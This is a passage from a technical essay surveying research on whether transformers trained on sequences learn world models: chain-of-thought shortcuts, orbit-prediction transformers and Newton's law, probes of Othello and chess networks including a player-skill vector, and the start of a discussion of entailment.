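With *k* = 139, *m* = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1 per cent. But it holds only for new examples from the same distribution as the training data, and gives no guarantee for longer strings if these were absent or very rare in training.

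Yang, Li and colleagues apply the argument to models that solve problems in steps. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes all its steps into one text and can read all of it. A *recursive* model opens a separate text for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. They prove that a chain-of-thought transformer can imitate a recursive one with little extra size, so on familiar problems recursion offers at most a modest advantage. However, the full chain-of-thought text contains regularities that happen to predict the answer in training, and a rule that relies on one of them may be shorter than the correct rule.

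They trained a chain-of-thought model and a recursive model on nested arithmetic, with answers from 0 to 9 and written-out solutions of up to 595 tokens. Both were nearly perfect within this range. When solutions were 1.25 to 1.5 times the length limit, the chain-of-thought model got 24.5 per cent right and the recursive model got 99.3 per cent. At more than five times the limit, the scores were 9.7 and 76.4 per cent.

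To find out what the chain-of-thought model had learned, the researchers made the result of an inner step equal the final answer in every training example, so that copying it would work as a shortcut. When the two differed in the test, the model gave the inner result 92.7 per cent of the time and the right answer 7 per cent of the time. The recursive model, which could not see the inner result when giving its final answer, was right 87.3 per cent of the time. Both models could represent the correct rule, so the difference came from which other rules fitted the same data. Limiting what each step can see requires someone to decide in advance what it needs, which is easy for nested arithmetic but much harder for ordinary text.

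## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that a line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. These rules predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later derived them from his law of gravity, in which the sun pulls each planet with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The same law also explains falling stones and the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained only to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

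They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and wrote each one as a sequence of positions recorded every week or every six months. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. The axes ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), so each bin was about two million kilometres wide. The training set contained 20 billion tokens, and the transformer had 109 million parameters.

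On solar systems it had not seen, the transformer predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that just repeats the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller. According to Newton, the masses of the bodies and their relative positions and velocities make up the state that determines the next position. The tokens give only positions, so the masses, the velocities and the force are latent variables.

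### The inductive-bias probe

Any learner that generalises from a few examples must favour some functions over others, and this preference is its *inductive bias*. Vafa and colleagues reason that a model that has learned a hidden state should favour functions of that state, and their inductive-bias probe tests whether it does.

The simplest version is for sources with a finite number of states. One of their sources is a walker on a line of five positions who starts at position 1. The tokens are *left*, *right* and *stay*, and the hidden state is the walker's position. *Right, right, left* and *right, stay, stay* both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state through different tokens. The probe then works as follows:

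1. Give each position a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Label 100 examples accordingly, and fine-tune a copy of the trained model on them.
3. Record the labels that this copy predicts for a fixed set of other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy of the model, 100 times in all.

Vafa and colleagues compute two measures from the predictions. *Respecting state* is how often the predictions agree for two sequences that end in the same state, and *distinguishing state* is how often they differ for two sequences that end in different states. A model that gave every sequence the same label would score perfectly on the first measure and fail the second. Because the labels are random, even an ideal learner gives two different states the same label half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model.

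On the line of five positions, every network that Vafa and colleagues trained always gave a legal move as its most probable next token. But an LSTM scored 0.78 for respecting state and 0.92 for distinguishing it, while a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. The networks had more trouble distinguishing two positions when both allowed the same moves, as the three middle positions do, and Vafa and colleagues found the same tendency with Othello boards. An ideal next-token predictor must distinguish the middle positions, because they differ in how soon the walker can reach an end. Either these networks predicted less well than their legal moves suggest, or fine-tuning did not make full use of distinctions the networks had already learned.

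Orbits have continuous states, so the probe has to compare degrees of similarity. Each of the 100 datasets now has a different random weighted sum of the Newtonian state as its output, with one labelled point from each of 100 sequences. The similarity of two inputs x and x′ is

similarity = −(average, over the 100 fine-tuned copies, of (prediction for x − prediction for x′)²)

Vafa and colleagues calculate the same quantity for an *oracle*, a linear model or small neural network that receives the true state as its input. They then group pairs of inputs by how similar the oracle's predictions are, and check whether the transformer's predictions are similar for the same pairs. If the transformer generalised based on the Newtonian state, the two similarities would rise together along a straight line. Instead, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions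 for nearly identical ones.

### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force itself, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points. The transformer's predictions at the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and looked for a formula that described its predictions. They used *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including

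F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five equations do not contain the distance. For comparison, an oracle predicted the force at each point from the two labelled points whose true states were most similar to that point's. The search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. They drew all five samples at random from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so the formulas can differ only because of which points were sampled and how the search ran. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when no short formula fits well, and a slightly different sample can then produce a completely different one. The five formulas are good evidence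 that the network's predictions do not follow Newton's law, but they are not good evidence that the network contains five different laws.

### How bins damage the map of space

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the model's design choices, starting with the bins. Gravity depends on distance, but a network with 7,000 separate tokens has no built-in measure of distance. At the start of training, the vectors for two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

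They took the weights that Vafa and colleagues had released and fitted a linear probe from each token's vector to its true coordinate. This gave an R² of about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using the coordinates recovered in this way, it broke up into four blurred clouds. They then studied the problem in small transformers trained on sine waves, where the quality of the map depended on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

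1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, ten times as many bins require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. When they went back to 7,000 bins and trained on up to 100 million tokens, the gains from more data slowed considerably. Wider vectors helped little, but cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a lot.

Liu and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they call the poor map a deal-breaker for learning gravity. Each token identifies its bin exactly, so the network has the position to within a bin from the first layer onwards, and its accurate forecasts show that it uses this information. But the tokens lack a simple linear layout that would make distances easy to compute in a later task. Liu and colleagues accept that the network might store a map in some nonlinear form.

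One remedy is to use the coordinates themselves as inputs and outputs, but Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up when a network forecasts many steps ahead from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Bins remove some of the error by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead kept the coordinates continuous and added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from slightly wrong histories. They tested this on a simpler dataset with one planet and a fixed sun. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave smaller errors than the best choice of bins for every size of training set. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than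 bins when there was plenty of data, which fits what Vafa and colleagues had found.

### Ellipses or forces

The improved network still did not represent forces precisely. When its input was the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and its orientation with an R² of about 0.998, but forces with only about 0.9. Liu and colleagues then restricted the input to the last two positions, which are enough to estimate where the planet is and how fast it is moving. The probes now recovered forces with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Context lengths in between gave intermediate results.

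Both descriptions predict the same orbit. Suppose the sun is at the origin, its pull at distance r is 1/r² in suitable units, and a planet starts at (1, 0), moving at right angles to the sun's direction at a speed of 1.225. The Newtonian method stores the planet's position and velocity. It calculates a pull of 1 towards the sun, adjusts the velocity slightly, moves the planet slightly, and repeats. After 0.2 units of time, the planet is at (0.980, 0.243).

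The Keplerian method stores an ellipse and the planet's place on it. The planet is at its closest point to the sun, where the size and shape of the ellipse follow from the distance r and speed v:

half the long axis = 1 / (2/r − v²) = 1 / (2 − 1.5) = 2

eccentricity = rv² − 1 = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5

The eccentricity measures how stretched the ellipse is. This ellipse has its closest point at distance 1 and its farthest at distance 3. We can then use Kepler's rule of equal areas, which doesn't involve a force, to find the planet's position after 0.2 units of time. The result is again (0.980, 0.243).

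Each method needs four numbers. One stores two coordinates and two components of velocity, while the other stores the ellipse's size, shape and orientation and the time since the planet was closest to the sun. Either set can be calculated from the other, so both are sufficient statistics, and with exact data they give the same predictions and the same code length. The loss alone therefore cannot determine which method a network learns. The identifiability theorems for language models cannot determine this either, because they mainly constrain the final layer and not the computation before it.

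In practice, networks that learned the ellipse predicted the orbits better, and so compressed the data better, than networks that learned Newton's forces. Networks with longer contexts made smaller errors, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse's greater robustness to noise. The noise level that worked best was 0.1 in each coordinate, while a planet at distance 1 moves only about 0.2 between observations. Two such noisy positions give a poor estimate of its velocity, whereas fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the noise. When Liu and colleagues shortened the context to obtain a network that represents forces, they therefore withheld information that would have improved its predictions.

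It is also debatable whether force was the hidden cause of the original data. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. They generated the positions by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on a known ellipse at a given time. A network that represented ellipses would therefore be closer to the program that produced its data than one that represented forces. Under minimum description length, Newton's law has an advantage when the data include motions that ellipses do not describe, such as three bodies of similar mass pulling on one another, because one short law then replaces many special cases. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), similarly suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, to favour Newton's law.

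The evidence for these two internal descriptions comes from linear probes, without interventions. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) warns that a linear probe can read almost any sufficiently smooth quantity from a large enough set of nonlinear features, even random ones. The sun's pull in Liu and colleagues' data is such a quantity because it depends only on the planet's current position, so the value of 0.999 is weak evidence on its own. The reversal between long and short contexts is stronger evidence because both cases used the same probes. The results also come from a simpler problem than the original, so they do not establish that the network with 7,000 bins represented ellipses.

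Restricting or rearranging a network's input can also help when the data has no second description. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, used grids of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and the number of black cells around it. A network was given eight frames produced by an unfamiliar rule and had to predict the next eight. A standard convolutional network predicted 96.3 per cent of cells correctly but got only 18.9 per cent of the continuations entirely right. A small transformer got 25.8 per cent entirely right. This rose to 99.9 per cent when each token also included the cell's neighbourhood from the previous frame, so that it contained both a situation and its outcome. Both standard networks had the evidence they needed, so they failed because training did not reliably find the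 rule.

### Whether fine-tuning on forces is a fair test

The force experiment partly tests for information that the orbits hardly contain. A planet's path around a much heavier star barely depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The transformer saw only positions. Vafa and colleagues partly corrected for this by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the training data. One point would be enough under Newton's law, since a force of 8 at distance 1 means a force of 2 at distance 2. But the transformer would have to store a separate constant for each of 1,000 test orbits during fine-tuning, whereas the oracle was given the masses.

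They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies move noticeably, so their masses can be inferred from their positions. The transformer still generalised poorly by Newtonian state, even with two labelled points from every orbit, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ. Missing information about mass therefore does not explain the whole failure.

The direction of the force is a better test in this respect because it does not depend on the masses. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained a transformer of similar size, also with 7,000 bins, on 100,000 orbits, then fine-tuned it on 25 force vectors per orbit. The average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions was 0.34, where 1 is perfect and random guesses would average 0. A network can solve this task without having learned anything about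 gravity, because the force always points from the planet to the star and the input includes both positions. A low score therefore suggests that the network is poor at turning its bins into geometry, as expected from the poor map of space.

Christou and colleagues also found that the starting model matters. One of their models used positions relative to the star and had an extra training task, to predict how its internal representation of a planet changes as the planet moves. It was given no forces or masses before fine-tuning, but it reached 0.54 with the same labels and the same number of fine-tuning steps. This comparison used only one pre-training run of each model, but it suggests that the results of such tests depend partly on what a model learned earlier, and not only on the limits of fine-tuning. A different model forecast the standard test orbits best, so forecasting accuracy did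 not predict which model would learn forces best.

The general probe is also limited when states are continuous. With a finite set of states, only whether two inputs share a state matters, so the model's encoding makes no difference. For orbits, the target is a weighted sum of Newton's variables, which would be hard for a network organised around ellipses to learn even if it held the same information. Two points on opposite sides of an orbit share the ellipse's size, shape and orientation, which are Kepler's terms, but have very different positions and velocities, which are Newton's. A low score can therefore mean that the network stores the state in other terms.

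Fine-tuning can also bypass a representation that the network already has. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers. Its activations developed a recognisable map of the world. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic by fine-tuning. Starting from the same map, a network fine-tuned on questions about angles could also use the new cities in other kinds of question, but one fine-tuned on distances could not. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed a simple linear network mathematically and found that the reuse of earlier learning depends on the size of the initial weights. In some cases, the fine-tuned result does not depend on the earlier training at all.

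In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the coordinates of a planet at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked for the force at the other times. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but did not identify the values as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although all three models can state Newton's law. A model can therefore know a law without applying it, so the orbit transformer could have some representation of the relevant quantities despite its similar failure.

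Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, and their probe is a fair test of how such an algorithm generalises from new examples. The result is strong evidence that accurate orbit prediction did not give the transformer a law of gravity that it readily applies to new tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about what the transformer's activations contained before fine-tuning. Running the same probe on Liu and colleagues' two-position network, from which forces are easy to read, would be a useful control. If that network also failed, the original result would be more informative about fine-tuning than about what models learn from next-token prediction.

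## Chess and Othello: the board and the strength of the players

Records of board games are a clearer test than planetary orbits in one respect, because the hidden cause is less open to dispute. A record lists only the moves, but these determine exactly what is on the board, and the board determines which moves are legal next. A network that learns to predict moves is never given the board, but researchers can calculate the position after every move and compare it with the network's activations. Games between people have a second hidden cause, the strength of the players, which influences their moves but is not listed in the record.

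### Reconstructing the Othello board

Othello begins with four discs in the centre of an 8 × 8 board. A player puts a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs. The enclosed discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the colour of one square may depend on moves all over the board.

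In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token names one of the 60 squares where a player can put a disc. In new games, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorised games, they trained another without any games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent, so memorised sequences cannot explain the result.

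Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25 per cent on an untrained network. To test whether the network uses this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour. The network's predictions then changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

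Researchers had needed a nonlinear probe because of how they labelled the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe then read the squares with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent with black and white labels. The direction in the activations that represents "mine" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for black would have to reverse its weights every turn, but its weights are fixed.

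The distinction between "mine" and "yours" is also all that a predictor of random games needs. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the same moves would be legal, now and for the rest of the game. The records never mention colour, so the labels "black" and "white" are as arbitrary here as the names Ann and Ben were.

The linear code made interventions simpler. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" vector for that square to the residual stream. If the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, they compared these with the network's eight most probable moves and counted the mismatches. Their method averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' more complicated method and 2.72 with no intervention.

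Probes can achieve some of their accuracy easily because much of an Othello board can be guessed. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested a classifier given only whether a square had been played on, by which player and how long ago. It got about 80 per cent of squares right without calculating any colour changes. The linear probe for black and white scored lower than this in Garg's retest, so it provides no evidence that the network computes the board. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 per cent, which closes 92 per cent of the gap between the classifier and perfect accuracy. A classifier that roughly estimated the colour changes would score closer to the probe, but the result strongly suggests that the network computes them. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes also work on networks trained on several variants of the game.

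### Chess games between people

Random moves have no purpose behind them, unlike most text. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, therefore trained transformers on 16 million games people had played on the website Lichess. One network had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. Both processed games one character at a time in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and were trained only to predict the next character.

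The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and the smaller one 99.6 per cent. The larger one also scored 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win, against the lowest level of Stockfish, a leading chess program. At that level, Stockfish plays about as well as a casual club player. The network was not repeating games from its training data, since all 100 games in a sample differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

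Karvonen trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of the twelve kinds of piece, counting white and black separately. Following Nanda and colleagues, Karvonen used one set of probes for white's moves and another for black's. On 10,000 new games, the probes classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly for the larger network and 99.1 per cent for the smaller one. Probes on untrained networks got about 75 per cent. The interventions are important evidence because, as in Othello, a classifier with simple information about the moves might beat the untrained networks. For instance, it could guess that a square still holds the last piece to land there.

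To intervene, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the activations but not from the text. For example, if the network was about to move a pawn from c2 to c3, Karvonen subtracted the vector for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream and sampled five new moves. A move counted as a success if it was legal on a board without that pawn. The table shows the percentage of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

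| Network | Legal on the original board | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no intervention | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, piece deleted | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers, no intervention | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, piece deleted | 81.8 | 90.4 |

Without the intervention, most of the illegal moves on the altered board are attempts to move the missing piece. In the larger network, the intervention did more than suppress those attempts. With it, the share of the network's moves that were legal on the altered board was 6.6 percentage points higher than the share that were legal on the original, so at least 6.6% of the moves must have been possible only with the piece gone, such as a queen moving to the square where the pawn had been. The network therefore treats the square as empty in at least some of its other calculations. The intervention also blurred the positions of other pawns,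 which may explain some of the remaining illegal moves.

### The strength of the players

Playing strength, unlike the board, is a property of the people who produced the record. Players on Lichess have a rating that rises when they win and falls when they lose. The networks were never given these ratings, but strong and weak players choose different moves, so an estimate of strength helps to predict the next move.

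Karvonen trained a linear probe to predict white's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle of that range would rarely be far wrong. Karvonen therefore tested whether a probe could separate players below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the larger network and 69.3 per cent on an untrained one of the same size. The probe for strength was most accurate at the last layer, while the probes for the board were most accurate at earlier layers. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the state of the board and some candidate moves while it estimates the players' strength, and then uses that estimate to choose among the moves.

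To test whether the players' strength affects the network's choice of move, Karvonen took the average activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. Adding this *skill vector* to the activations should make the network play as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should make the network play as if they were weaker. The next table shows the results over 5,000 games against Stockfish, which had a different search limit than in the earlier games. Half the tests began from the normal starting position and half from positions reached by 20 random moves.

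| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Subtracting the vector might weaken play by damaging the network, although Karvonen chose changes small enough to keep over 98 per cent of the moves legal. That adding the vector improves play is better evidence, because random damage should not make a network win more often. Adding it helped most on the random positions, where the larger network won 2.6 times as many points as before.

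The reason is that training rewards the network for predicting the players' moves, not for winning. Suppose that weak players blunder on 20 per cent of their moves and strong players on 5 per cent. Each blunder then multiplies the odds that the player is weak by four, so five blunders multiply them by about a thousand. Twenty random moves contain many blunders, so the best prediction is that more will follow, even if the network could find a better move. Karvonen's probe supports this explanation, since it classified the players as weak in 99.4 per cent of 4,000 games with random openings. On normal positions, the vector had less to correct, and the average player in the training data was already stronger than the network.

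The skill vector restored about half of the performance that the larger network lost after random openings. The rest of the loss may come from positions that are unfamiliar or already bad. The network's inference that weak players had made the opening moves was reasonable but wrong, because a random generator had made them and the training data included no such games. It may also be impossible to tell from the game records whether a player was weak or just careless that day, as it was impossible to tell from the documents in the earlier example whether they had two authors or one author with two moods. The network can learn a difference in the quality of play, which is labelled as skill because the probe was trained on player ratings.

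### When a network is told the rating

When a network plays at a weaker level, it may stop working out important facts about the position, or it may work them out and still choose a worse move. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human moves at a given strength. Maia-2 receives the position and the players' ratings as inputs, so it does not have to infer them. Jiao and colleagues could therefore change the rating while keeping the position and the weights the same. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones.

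They first trained linear probes for 172 facts about a position, such as whether an opponent threatens a particular piece. The probes were about 96 per cent accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the players' rating. A probe trained at one rating also worked well at the others. This is not very surprising, because all 172 facts follow from the position, which Maia-2 receives as input at every rating.

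In a second, more informative experiment, Jiao and colleagues froze all of Maia-2 except its final layer, which converts the activations into moves, and retrained that layer to choose the best move. They did this separately for 71 of the facts, using positions in which that fact mattered. At ratings below 1200, the share of new positions in which the model chose the best move rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. The share was still 80.0 per cent when they trained the new layer only on activations from the highest rating. The activations at low ratings therefore contained most of what the final layer needed to find the best move.

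Retraining could also have added new chess knowledge to the final layer, but a layer trained on one fact usually did worse than the original on positions where other facts mattered, so its play had not improved overall. Jiao and colleagues also strengthened features linked to the relevant fact without retraining anything. This raised the lowest group's score to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent when they strengthened randomly chosen features. The experiments suggest that a low rating mainly changes how Maia-2 uses the information it has computed about the position. They do not show where in the network this happens, because the rating enters Maia-2 before the final layer. The 172 facts also concern only the current position, so a low rating might still reduce how far ahead the network calculates.

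Karvonen's networks may work similarly, since adding a single vector restored much of their playing strength. But they had to infer the rating and the board position from the moves, and nobody has run the test with a retrained final layer on these networks.

### Networks that do not generalise by board

The interventions show that these networks use a board to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether Othello networks also use the board to learn something new by applying the inductive-bias probe, this time with random labels for boards. The table shows how well each network recognised the same board when different moves led to it, and how well it distinguished different boards (1 is perfect, 0 is uninformative). Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that, like recurrent networks, carry a fixed-size summary forward.

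| Network | Same board, untrained | Same board, trained on Othello | Different boards, untrained | Different boards, trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Before fine-tuning, the trained networks' most probable move was legal at least 99 per cent of the time. Yet learning Othello made all five networks worse at distinguishing different boards. It made four better at recognising when boards were the same, but the transformer did not improve at this.

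Vafa and colleagues found that the networks were especially likely to confuse different boards with the same legal moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed, and the other networks showed the same pattern. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board. Mamba networks often got some squares wrong, but the board they produced still allowed exactly the right moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks often recover only enough of the board to work out the legal moves.

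Vafa and colleagues' Othello test only uses positions from the first ten moves of a game that can last 60. In a random sample of games, two sequences that reach the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by checking which moves had occurred. To prevent this, the researchers chose one board that many openings reach after ten moves, and used 210 of those openings along with the earlier positions in each.

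### A board built from local rules

Researchers who studied the internal workings of Othello-GPT in 2024 described it as a "bag of heuristics", and Vafa and colleagues cite this work to support their conclusion. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just put a disc on A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This is often right, because the new disc may have captured the two beside it. But the neuron responds regardless of who owned those discs, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The rule also applies only to that row and corner of the board, so other places need their own rules.

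A short program for Othello would go through the game one move at a time and apply the same capturing rule everywhere. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to update the board once for each move, and Othello-GPT has eight. Othello-GPT therefore has to calculate the board from the whole list of moves in a few parallel steps, and a large set of local rules is a natural way to do that. The set might have a short description, such as "apply this check at every square in every direction". But next-token training does not directly reward a short description, and a network that learns each local rule separately may learn some less well than others.

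The network's errors are consistent with this. In Garg's test, its most probable move was illegal in 0.06 per cent of all positions but in 1.3 per cent of those that followed a pass, when a player has no legal move and the record does not mark the missed turn. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1 per cent by move 58. Nanda and colleagues found that the network starts to work differently around the middle of the game, so the late errors are not just mistakes about the last few discs. From then on, it often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares is legal, so simpler checks may be enough. But changing the board in the activations still changed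 the predicted moves late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler checks.

A network can have a usable representation of the board without having a short, general algorithm for computing it. The Othello network's many local rules write their results into the same set of directions, one for each state of each square, and later parts of the network read them from there. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the earlier research as describing a two-step process, in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Cao and colleagues describe more recent work that fitted a decision tree to each neuron and found that the neurons that check for enclosed discs are mainly in layers 5 and 6.

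### Why a network can use the board and still transfer poorly

Probes and interventions show that the network represents the board and that this representation affects its next move. To score perfectly at recognising the same board when it is reached by different moves, the network must also make predictions that depend only on the board. Othello-GPT's activations contain other information, such as which discs the last move turned over. During fine-tuning, the random labels may happen to match some of this information, and the network may then treat two routes to the same board differently. One of Vafa and colleagues' checks fits this explanation. When they increased the number of labelled examples from 100 to 500, the transformer became better at distinguishing different boards (from 0.62 to 0.85) but worse at recognising the same one (from 0.70 to 0.58). With more labels to fit, it seems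 to have relied more on details of the sequence.

In random games, every legal move is equally likely, so two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction. The network needs to tell them apart to predict later moves, but it can do that in its middle layers and discard the difference before the output. Li and colleagues' results suggest that it discards some of this information. The error rate of their nonlinear probe was 1.7 per cent after the seventh layer and 4.6 per cent after the eighth and last. A new task that uses the last layer therefore starts with a poorer representation of the board than the one researchers found using probes and interventions.

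The random labels may also make some networks look worse than they are. Suppose a network stores the board perfectly as 64 separate squares. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, it will probably give similar answers for boards that differ in only one or two discs, because most of its inputs are the same. The random labels for those boards are unrelated, so the network gets a low score for distinguishing them. It would still get a perfect score for recognising the same board, so the transformer's 0.70 on that measure is stronger evidence against it than its score for distinguishing boards.

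Vafa and colleagues also tried three tasks that depend more naturally on the squares: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges. Training on Othello helped all five types of network on every task. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75 to 96 per cent on the first task, from 86 to 97 per cent on the second, and from 97 to nearly 100 per cent on the third. Vafa and colleagues emphasise that trained networks with better inductive-bias scores also tended to do better on these tasks. But the scores do not predict the benefit of training, since the same training made all five networks worse at distinguishing boards. The networks had learned something reusable about the squares, even though they did not treat each board as a single state.

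### How much the training games matter

All the Othello networks described above learned from millions of random games. Li and colleagues also trained one on championship games between people, but had only about 140,000 of these, including the test games. This network's most probable move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, and the best nonlinear probe had an error rate of 9.4 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for the network trained on random games. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and others showed in 2024 that a network trained on championship games can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Cao and colleagues suggest that a network can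 predict legal moves and represent the board in a way that probes can read, while still relying on memorised patterns in familiar games.

The championship network might have failed because people play a narrow range of games, or because it was trained on too few. Karvonen suspected that it had too few games, and the chess results support this. With 16 million human games, about 120 times as many as in the main Othello collection, a network of the same size learned a representation of the board that probes could read with 99 per cent accuracy. The larger network also coped with unfamiliar positions. With the skill vector added, it scored 43.2 per cent against Stockfish in games that began with 20 random moves, which would have been unlikely if it had often made illegal moves. But chess and Othello differ in many other ways, and Karvonen did not test whether the networks respond the same way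 to different sequences of moves that lead to the same position.

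## Sentence meaning: entailment in the probabilities of a language model

In chess and Othello, the moves determine the board exactly. Nothing so exact connects the words of a text to their meaning, and Bender and Koller argue that text alone gives a learner no access to it. But meaning does influence which sentences people put next to each other. Merrill, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with three ways to continue after "I have two cats":

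- "I don't have a cat" contradicts what the speaker has just said.
- "I have a cat" is true but tells the listener nothing new.
- "One is orange" is consistent with the first sentence and adds to it.

People usually avoid redundancy as well as contradiction, so only "One is orange" is a likely continuation. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that facts about which sentences occur together could serve as data for a theory of meaning.

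*Entailment* is the relation that researchers have studied most closely. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation where x is true. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat" but not "One is orange". Entailment is only part of meaning, since a model could learn every entailment between sentences about cats without connecting those sentences to actual cats.

### A speaker who never wastes words

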